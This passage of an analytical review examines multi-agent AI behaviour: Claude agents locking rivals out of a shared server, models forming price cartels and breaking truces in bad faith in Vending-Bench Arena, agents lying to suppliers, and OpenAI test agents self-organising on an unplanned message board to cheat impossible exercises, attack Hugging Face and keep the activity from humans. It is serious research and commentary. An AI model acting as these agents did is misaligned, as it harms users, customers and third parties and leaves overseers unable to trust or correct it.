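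But general alignment scores do not fully explain them. Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions on behalf of its users somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, yet its truce rate was 98 per cent. Anthropic's broadest alignment test uses another model to probe a single Claude model in simulated scenarios, so its scores may reveal little about how a model treats other agents that get in its way.

Sonnet 5 appears to have had the second-highest share of truces, after Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text gives no figure for it. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as less capable than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, and far less capable than Mythos 5. If the ranking is right, cyber skill does not determine how often a model reaches a truce, and something in the training of the newer models may matter more. Sonnet 5 might also have found it harder to lock its rivals out, leaving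 it with fewer alternatives to a truce.

Testing Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it is more aligned than Mythos 5 on an automated audit and comparable on many general tests, but substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. The card's multi-agent tests cover web search and programming. If Opus 5 were put through the server conflict and made peace with fewer lockouts than Mythos 5, its alignment or weaker cyber skills would be a more likely cause than its general ability.

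The agents may also have suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considers this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models, and an agent that expects researchers to read its messages might apologise more readily. However, when Anthropic suppressed this suspicion inside the model during other evaluations, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. That makes the explanation less likely, although those evaluations did not involve rival agents on a server.

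Every group consisted of copies of a single model, which could make truces more or less likely. Copies may escalate in the same way at the same time, but each can guess how the others will respond to a proposal by considering how it would respond itself. In a mixed group, a single Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept fighting could prevent a truce that two Mythos 5 agents wanted, or provoke them into locking it out permanently.

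### Considering others and knowing when to stop

Anthropic suspects that successful truces have two components. One is thoughtfulness about other agents, which means working out what they think, predicting how they will react and acting accordingly. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals.

The agents' own reasoning complicates this explanation. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its version of the backend as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. To plan this, the agent had to predict fairly well what the rival had built and how it would respond, but it may not have considered the rival's motives. The Rust agent in the contest also understood its rivals' motives, and used this to look for measures that suited itself. Understanding others helps an agent both find an agreement and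 get better terms for itself.

Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal workings indicates that the model is sometimes aware that an action is wrong while carrying it out, so the agents' bad behaviour is not simply a failure to recognise it as bad. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about trust from its multi-agent experiments. The models know in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they are not disposed to act on that knowledge unprompted. Similarly, a model could know that other agents may have legitimate instructions of their own and still not consider this when its work disappears.

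The other component is judgement about when to stop and defer to a human. Developers want agents to work unsupervised for long periods and overcome obstacles, but also to notice when an obstacle reflects somebody else's legitimate wishes. The persistence that helps agents overcome obstacles can also lead them to override those wishes, which is why Anthropic calls autonomy "dual-use". Anthropic leaves open how to strike the balance.

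In simple cases, an agent could compare the time it would lose by asking with the damage it might do. Suppose a human takes half an hour to reply, and overwriting a colleague's work would waste ten hours. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the work belongs to a colleague is above 5 per cent (0.5/10). An agent should therefore ask long before it is sure the work is a colleague's, at least when a mistake would do a lot of damage and somebody is available to answer.

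Deferring to a human is also different from giving way to a rival. In the passive episodes, two agents stopped taking part and left the backend to the third. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but together they rewarded the agent most willing to continue. Training agents only to avoid conflict could produce more of these endings. An agent that stopped and told its users why would serve them better.

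Anthropic did not test the two components separately. Researchers could test the first by requiring agents to write down what the others are probably trying to achieve before interfering with anyone's work. They could test the second by varying how quickly a human answers requests for help. If writing these predictions reduced lockouts in the older models, that would support Anthropic's explanation of those models' behaviour.

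### What the server allowed

Outside commentators have focused on the conditions that made the fighting possible. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, argues that conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. Since all the models faced the same task, this explains why the agents fought but not why only some models usually made peace.

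Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher who also spoke to TechRadar, emphasises that two agents can cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. He warns that an agent can make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual. He recommends restricting each agent to the permissions its task requires and having humans approve sensitive actions.

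*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the experiment is closer to a stress test, because two of its conditions seldom occur together in normal use. The researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks, and they gave the agents administrator rights, which let them control one another's access to the server. The post gives no data on how often these conditions coincide, and the fight among agents solving maths problems shows that similar conflicts can begin by accident.

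The post is more convincing when it warns against using the 98 per cent figure to estimate practical risks. The figure covers only cases where a conflict already existed, and the experiment did not measure how often conflicts arise. If one shared workspace in 1,000 had such a conflict and 2 per cent of conflicts did not end in a truce, one workspace in 50,000 would be affected. If one workspace in ten had a conflict, one in 500 would be affected. The post also points out that Anthropic published no formal paper, appendix or code with its results, so outsiders cannot check how it classified the episodes.

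The post's proposed remedies are limits on the resources agents can use, fixed conditions for stopping and consulting a human, narrower permissions, and an independent check that the result is what the user wanted. The agents could not change these rules, even if they all agreed to. A coordinator with real control over the work could also have chosen one language before the agents began. These proposals are plausible, and the independent check would address the contest directly because it would have caught the losing agents dropping their instructions.

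However, the experiment provides no evidence that any of them would work, because Anthropic did not vary the environment. Each group started without knowing about the others' tasks, and no group had narrower permissions. The results can be used to compare models, but they cannot show how much of the fighting was due to this lack of knowledge, to administrator rights or to the lack of a human on call.

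A follow-up could vary two of these conditions by telling some groups at the start that other agents had different instructions, and by preventing agents in some groups from removing each other's access. If misunderstanding causes most of the fighting, the information should help even when agents keep full rights. Narrower rights should help more if the main cause is the advantage of striking first. With 120 episodes for each of the four combinations, the margin of error on the difference between two truce rates near 50 per cent would be about 13 percentage points. Mythos 5's truce rate of 98 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement, so researchers would learn more from the older models, or from counting how often and for how long Mythos 5 agents locked each other out.

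## Simulated markets and societies

The three agents on Anthropic's server had a single dispute and four hours to settle it. Longer simulations give agents a shop or a town to run for simulated days or months, along with money, rivals that can remember how they were treated, and many more moves than "cooperate" and "defect". Some of the agents' actions don't fit in a payoff table. For example, in a simulated market described in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so.

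These simulations use so much computing that researchers can afford only a few runs. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, says one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. A run costs $104 in fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company runs each model five or six times, whereas Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of a game with each model.

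Averages over five runs are imprecise. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Claude Opus 5 an average of $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, and Opus 4.7 $10,937, plus or minus $1,181. A few more runs could easily reverse their order. Five runs are also rarely enough to tell why a seller ended the year poor, because many causes act at once, such as setting bad prices, trusting a dishonest supplier or losing a price war.

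### Three sellers on one street

In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and tries to finish the year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some of the suppliers are adversarial. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

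In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. Each model knew that its rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because they had human pseudonyms.

Sol proposed the first cartel. All three sellers bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and that Opus also charged $2.14 the next day.

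A calculation shows why the agreement was so fragile. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents on 30 bottles, or $19.50 a day. A seller that charges $2.14 while the others hold their price makes 64 cents on all 90 bottles, or $57.60. Once the others match it, each makes $19.20 a day, only 30 cents less than under the agreement. The seller that cut its price first gained $38.10 in one day, and it would take 127 days of the lower profits to cancel that gain.

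Matching a price cut, as Opus did, is therefore a weak deterrent. A permanent price war down to cost would be much stronger, because it would wipe out the cheat's later profits. Under that threat, a seller would do best to keep the agreement if the chance of another day of trading were above about 66 per cent, and for most of a year-long game that chance is far higher. But the sellers carrying out the threat would also give up their own profits, and towards the end of the year a cheat would have little future profit left to lose.

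### Truces offered in bad faith

Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. The model tried to divide the products among the sellers and agreed on minimum prices, while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which cites Andon Labs' post on the experiment, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

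These counts do not show that Opus 5 was the least trustworthy of the three, because they leave out how many agreements each model made. Opus 5 could have broken 11 of 40 agreements and kept most of them, while Kimi K3 could have broken the only one it made. The 14 breaches also came from a handful of games in which each breach could provoke the next. Breaches can also be hard to count. Opus 5's cut to $2.14 went below the agreed floor, but only after Sol had done so.

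The plans are more informative than the counts. An agent that abandons an agreement after a rival cheats is behaving much like tit-for-tat, but one that plans to cheat while it is still negotiating is using the agreement to influence its rivals' prices. If the sellers in the example had no agreement and competition had pushed the price down to $1.60, undercutting by a cent would earn 9 cents on each of 90 bottles, or $8.10 a day. If a seller first persuades the others to charge $2.15, undercutting them by a cent earns $57.60, about seven times as much. A seller can therefore earn more by breaking an unenforced agreement than by having no agreement, while the sellers who trusted it are left with unsold stock.

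In the software conflict, by contrast, the agents that lost the speed contest kept their agreement. They were copies of one model, while the sellers were different models competing for money. The two groups may have behaved differently because of the models used, the mixture of models or the goal.

A false offer works only on a rival that believes it, so it matters whether agents can spot unreliable partners. Anthropic tested part of this ability by having a Claude agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. Newer models did better. As the rate of lying was raised, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85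 per cent.

More capable agents may therefore be harder to fool, at least about facts that another source can contradict. But no other source can show today that a promise about tomorrow's price is false, so a partner's record of keeping promises would be more useful for judging it. The pseudonyms in the Arena would not prevent an agent from keeping such a record within one game.

Opus 5 also used a kind of social pressure on its rivals to keep prices high. It began selling goods to them wholesale, offered discounts only to those that kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, similarly planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

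A broken truce in this market can benefit customers. When Sol undercut the price floor, people paid a cent less for water, and a real price war would have saved them more. The willingness to deceive is still worrying, because it could also do harm in an honest partnership. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

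### Complaints that nobody answered

In explaining why agents trust badly, Anthropic writes that they have "no court to appeal to". In the Arena, the location's management looked like a court, since sellers could complain to it, but it never intervened. After Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained about Opus and asked management to step in, fine Opus or disqualify it, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

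TechRepublic suggests that an agent with a hard business target and a weak complaint channel may learn that complaints and ethical limits do not change the outcome. That is plausible, but the order of events does not fully support it. Sol cut its price before it sent this complaint, so management's silence cannot have caused that breach, though it could have encouraged later ones. Andon Labs could check this by comparing how often agents broke agreements before and after the first unanswered complaint in each game's logs. A stronger test would be to run some games with a management that responds to complaints and others with no complaint channel.

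A manager that responded to accusations would also need to check them against the price history, which a simulation can easily record. If it had simply fined whomever Sol accused, it would have punished Opus for following Sol's price cut, and agents would soon have had reason to accuse their rivals of anything. The manager would also have to decide which agreements to protect, since enforcing the $2.15 price floor would have made the cartel work. Enforceable contracts raise the same problem, because a mechanism that holds agents to their promises will also hold them to promises made at the customers' expense.

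### Collusion through a public price list

Anthropic studied cartels in a simpler setting, a Bertrand pricing game in which sellers offer the same product and compete only on price. In a single round, standard theory predicts that the price will fall to the wholesale cost, because a rival can undercut any seller who charges more. When the game repeats, a cartel can survive if the sellers expect to keep playing.

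Anthropic ran versions of the game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each would cover. The price floors mentioned earlier were in place by round three.

Theory suggests that larger groups should find collusion harder. With *n* sellers, each cartel member gets 1/*n* of the market's profit, but one that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of it for a round. If a price war then ends all profits, cooperating pays only when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67 per cent for three sellers and 87.5 per cent for eight. Anthropic reports collusion but does not separate the results by group size, so its account does not show whether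 the larger groups struggled more.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public price board to match each other's prices to the penny. Such a board can replace a private channel because every agent can see a price cut at once and respond in the next round. As in the earlier repeated games, easy monitoring helps sustain cooperation, whether or not that cooperation is good for anyone else. A designer who publishes every agent's conduct to support honest dealing may also give a cartel the information it needs.

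Matching prices do not prove collusion, however, because sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price, close to what they pay for the goods. Anthropic does not report how far the price stayed above 10 without messages, which would settle the question. The board was supporting a cartel if the agents matched at 18, but not if they matched at 10.01, which is about what competition would produce.

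### Whether better sellers collude more

Andon Labs has tested enough models to compare their business results with their conduct towards rivals. In September 2026, it ran four Arena games with the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. The table compares them with the July group. The Arena balances for July are approximate and come from TechFeed.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Price agreements in the Arena |
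|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 | Proposed or joined in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 | Proposed the first floor |
| Kimi K3 | – | $3,200 | Agreed to the floor |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | None |

GPT-6 Sol earned the most, both alone and in the Arena, and won three of its four games without joining a cartel, so a model can do well at business without colluding. The three models that did not collude finished with a combined total of about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the July group. Because the two groups used different models, this does not prove that the cartels lost money, but it gives no evidence that they raised earnings.

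Collusion by Claude models shows no steady trend over time. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3 and praised its own "pricing coordination". *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and showed none of the deception Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models. Fable 5 reversed this improvement. It was the only model to initiate collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5 formed cartels in every game, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Such large changes within a few months suggest that details of training affect collusion more than general ability does.

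Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than their predecessors, but the solo results are poor evidence that good behaviour lowers earnings. A model running a machine alone has no rivals to collude with, so a refusal to fix prices cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the solo version. GPT-6 Astra leads the solo ranking, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

Refusing to collude was not a sign of general honesty either. A model may have learned that cartels are wrong without learning to deal fairly with suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of what it had actually paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working context or its reasoning shows that it made the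 number up, so the false prices were not lapses of memory.

Opus 5's record is also relevant to Anthropic's point about individual alignment. It colluded in all six games, even though it was more aligned than Mythos 5 according to Anthropic's automated audit.

The models knew they were in a simulation, which may have made lying seem harmless. Andon Labs acknowledges this and treats the results as observations that are too limited to rank the models' reliability with confidence. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, does not think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

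### Ten agents to a town

The company Emergence AI studied how agents live together by simulating five worlds of ten agents each. In the world of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, no agent committed a crime and all ten survived. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes. The world of Grok 4.1 Fast agents collapsed in about four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents died out within a week.

These contrasts are striking, but each model was run in only one world. Ten agents in the same world are not ten independent tests, because each reacts to what the others do. One early theft might set off hundreds more, and the same agents might have stayed peaceful if the first dispute had gone differently. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single peaceful run is compatible with a model whose worlds turn violent up to 95 per cent of the time. Ten runs, all peaceful, would lower that limit to about 26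 per cent.

A world that collapses in four days has less time for crime than one that keeps going, so crimes per day would be a fairer comparison than the total. Extinction could result from violence, or from agents not being competent enough to keep themselves alive. Model size also complicates the comparison, since Flash, Fast and mini are their developers' names for lighter and cheaper models, while Sonnet is not the lightest Claude.

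Sonnet 4.6 had a clean record in the town, but it was one of the two models that rarely made peace in Anthropic's server conflict, so the clean record does not mean the model is peaceful in general. The town and the server differed in what the agents wanted and in what they could do to each other, and either difference might explain why the model behaved differently.

Claude agents began to steal and coerce when Emergence AI placed them among other models. They may have been responding in kind, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's games, or the other agents may have made resources scarcer. The Claude agents might also have copied what seemed normal in that town. Under any of these explanations, how a model behaves among its own copies would be a poor guide to how it behaves among other models.

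Emergence AI has since run eight towns. More towns make a ranking more reliable only if several have the same population and rules, because researchers can then tell a model's usual conduct from chance results in a single town.

### Swapping the neighbours

In the Arena, too, the other agents may have influenced the results. Opus 5 colluded when it competed alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the first cartel. Opus 5.5 did not collude, but neither did its two rivals. Its roughly thirty rejections suggest that it would have behaved well even among rivals that colluded, though the theft and coercion in the mixed town are a reason to check.

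Researchers could test whether a model's conduct depends mainly on which rivals it faces by placing each Claude model with each pair. If it does, Opus 5 should collude less beside GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and Opus 5.5 should collude more beside GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Twenty games in each of the four groups would be enough to detect a large difference. At the solo rate of $476 a run, Opus 5.5's share of the fees would be about $19,000. In a simulated town, researchers could replace one Claude agent at a time with a scripted thief to see how many thieves it takes before the others start stealing.

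An experiment could also test the idea that unenforced agreements can serve as weapons. Some groups of sellers would have no way to communicate, others would exchange promises that nobody enforces, and others would have a manager that checks prices and penalises false promises. The most trusting seller should earn more with unenforced promises than with no messages if promises mostly help sellers to cooperate, and less if they mostly serve as weapons. To keep cartels out of the results, the promises should concern something that does not hurt customers, such as sharing the cost of a delivery.

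## Incidents outside planned experiments

In the experiments and simulations described so far, researchers decided which agents would meet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate tests found one another, organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is the best evidence against Anthropic's claim if that claim is read broadly, to mean that capable agents coordinate on a large scale only when someone designs them or their surroundings for it.

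Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they spent six days at OpenAI studying the group's messages and the records of about 1,300 agents.

### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated, but they all drew software from one internal store. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them realised it could leave notes in the store for others and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000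 messages and files.

The founder of the July board did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had also used such boards since May, so the idea evidently occurred to agents more than once.

Intelligence alone may not explain why the agents deferred to others. Nobody designed this group, but according to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training the agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important role.

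### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget for it. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents often specialised in what they called "lanes" and passed parts of their assignments to others.

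The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, order others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

Other arrangements worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite an order to hold. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. Signatures could support reputations, because they tie a promise to a particular agent. But the agents introduced them only on 13 July, after much of the group had stopped running.

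Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent probably could not have. It did not find the general method of cheating it was looking for. The agents shared information well, but they also shared a mistaken belief, as copies of one model often do. They thought a reviewer would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained the answer improperly, and much of their effort rested on this belief. OpenAI had set up no such check, so agents could have passed by submitting answers that the group had worked out within hours of the board's first message.

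### Why agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of the search for information about scoring. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had used the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The table shows the reasons an automated analysis found for 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the automated labels closely.

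| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Most of these agents hoped to find something useful for their own exercise, so joining required little altruism. Sharing what they found is better evidence of cooperation, because it often brought them no clear benefit. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, whereas o3 agents in the imaginary company withheld information that they could have shared without losing anything.

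Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request private data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first obeyed. Agents could therefore restrain as well as encourage each other, though restraint was rare.

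Anderson suggests that bad behaviour spread through the group by peer example, but he notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat. The board may have mainly given them an excuse. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some agents a board on which their peers refuse to attack.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or leave it unable to finish its exercise. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. On 9 July, one agent agreed to run a test that might crash its own system, announced the test and never reported back. Other agents soon warned everybody not to repeat it.

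Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated until others told it to proceed. It concluded that its own prospects might already be "near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. The investigators could not determine how its experiment went.

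The volunteers may have thought they were sacrificing little, because several believed they had already seen the answer improperly and would fail anyway. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run has a 1 per cent chance of letting 300 others pass. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the group gains 3. Volunteering is worthwhile even if the agent values another's success only a hundredth as much as its own, because the group's gain is then worth 0.03 to it, which is more than the 0.02 it gives up.

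An agent with better prospects had proposed one kind of risky experiment, but it withdrew when its own turn came because it judged that the danger to its result outweighed the likely benefit. The volunteers also misjudged what they had to give up. Since OpenAI did not check how they had obtained their answers, some may have given up a pass for information that the group did not need.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two explanations for agents' sacrifices. If training taught agents to value a group's reward, they should volunteer when they expect the group to benefit. If they instead follow instructions they find in their surroundings, volunteering should depend on orders and pressure from recruiters. The post favours the second explanation but finds examples of both. One volunteer's reasoning included "We should obey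 collective", while others weighed costs and benefits.

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin offers similar hypotheses. He says that agents may give in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable, that training may have rewarded them for group results, and that they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing. Researchers could test the role of pressure by keeping the benefit to the group fixed and varying how often a recruiter repeats its request.

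### Nobody told a human

Anderson writes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. The records that Wijk and colleagues searched support this. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. Some thought that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others treated the board as the proper authority, and one of these found an exposed key and asked the board for urgent containment.

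The Claude agents on Anthropic's server had more reason to involve a human, because they were stuck in a conflict that a human could settle. The OpenAI agents were working together, and reporting this to a human would probably have ended an effort they hoped to benefit from. They were colluding against Hugging Face and against OpenAI, whose test they were trying to cheat.

Anderson also describes a case involving another company's model. During cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, but it shows that such behaviour need not come from one company's training. By contrast, the hacking group GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign among Claude agents itself, so that case is not evidence of agents organising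 themselves.

He expects groups like this to become more ambitious as models improve, since agents with goals too large to reach alone have the most reason to recruit others. He acknowledges that the OpenAI evidence is mixed, because the group kept to the modest aim of passing its test. He also argues that groups with persistent goals will be the ones to survive attempts to remove them, citing the fact that agents set up a board again after OpenAI had wiped an earlier one. But the agent that founded the July board was new and knew of no other board, so it looks more like the agent reinvented the idea than like the earlier group survived.

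### Six agents in a live laboratory

Agents do not always organise, even when they can communicate and have plenty of time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with email, chat, lasting memory and control of their own machines. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

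The agents could wake up every 30 minutes to look for work, or schedule tasks for themselves. They rarely used these options to pursue their own goals and usually asked humans for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no such initiative after repairing it.

Communication between agents can spread both bad habits and warnings. The agents picked up unsafe practices from one another and passed on libellous claims, but they also shared knowledge and, in one case, coordinated over suspicious requests.

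### A shared aim and nothing to fight over

The OpenAI agents shared a problem, could communicate, and had no instructions that set them against each other. A trick that one agent discovered could help all of them, and one agent passing did not make it harder for the others to pass. On Anthropic's server, at most one of the three agents could carry out its instructions. Those agents also found ways to exchange messages, so communication alone does not explain the difference. In the laboratory, the agents could communicate, but humans set most of their tasks and they had no common problem of this kind.

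The OpenAI group had conflicts, including disputes over shared files that one agent could overwrite. This fits the view that conflict depends partly on whether agents need the same scarce thing. Unpublished details of the real deployment behind Anthropic's server experiment could help test it.

The incident shows that large-scale coordination does not need a designer. Capability alone may still not be enough, because these agents also had training in teamwork and a strong shared motive. The incident also does not show that more capable agents coordinate more, since it includes no comparison with weaker models in the same position.

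It does allow a rough comparison between two models. Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model built to be highly persistent, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A search found that 1,074 agents running the internal model and 122 running Sol had used the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal model accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers, or roughly 665 of 700. That means about 62 per cent of its agents joined the attack, compared with about 29 per cent of the Sol agents. The models may have differed in their willingness to join, but the Sol agents may also have had smaller budgets or finished before the attack began.

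### What the records leave out

METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators are drawn to dramatic incidents and tend to miss agents that share a channel and do nothing unusual. Estimating how often agents behave this way would also require counting the cases in which they could have done so and did not.

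The same problem affects the OpenAI records, because the investigators' main search selected only agents that had used the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were only 6 per cent of them. Nobody has reported how many of the others found the board and left without using it.

OpenAI also shaped the account by setting the dates to be covered, removing some details, and limiting the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticises OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge worrying that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future,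 but they stand by their conclusions. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data, which counts in the records' favour.

They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may fail in the same way.

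A controlled rerun could show whether the agents would have attacked without the board, or without their teamwork training. But the investigators had no access to the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked its own researchers from using it too.

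## Tests of repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In a game with written payoffs, researchers can change only the rules and keep the agents and payoffs fixed, whereas nobody can rerun the attack on Hugging Face under different rules to see what would have prevented it. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, uses such games to compare four cooperation mechanisms.

### The same agents under different rules

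The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times under each mechanism, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

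Under *repetition*, agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds and had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round. Under *reputation*, they met new partners in every round and saw records of how those partners had behaved. A *mediator* is a third party with a published plan, and agents can let it choose for them. A *contract* sets payments between players based on what each one does, and takes effect only if all of them sign. The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each agent made a proposal, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to everyone.

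Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can, in principle, sustain as an equilibrium any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, as in the repeated games described earlier. The proofs all use a version of GRIM, in which the players fall back on the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the preferred outcome.

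The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. If everybody always defects and rejects every contract, no player gains by acting differently alone, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Finding out which equilibrium language models choose requires experiments.

### One contract and one mediator

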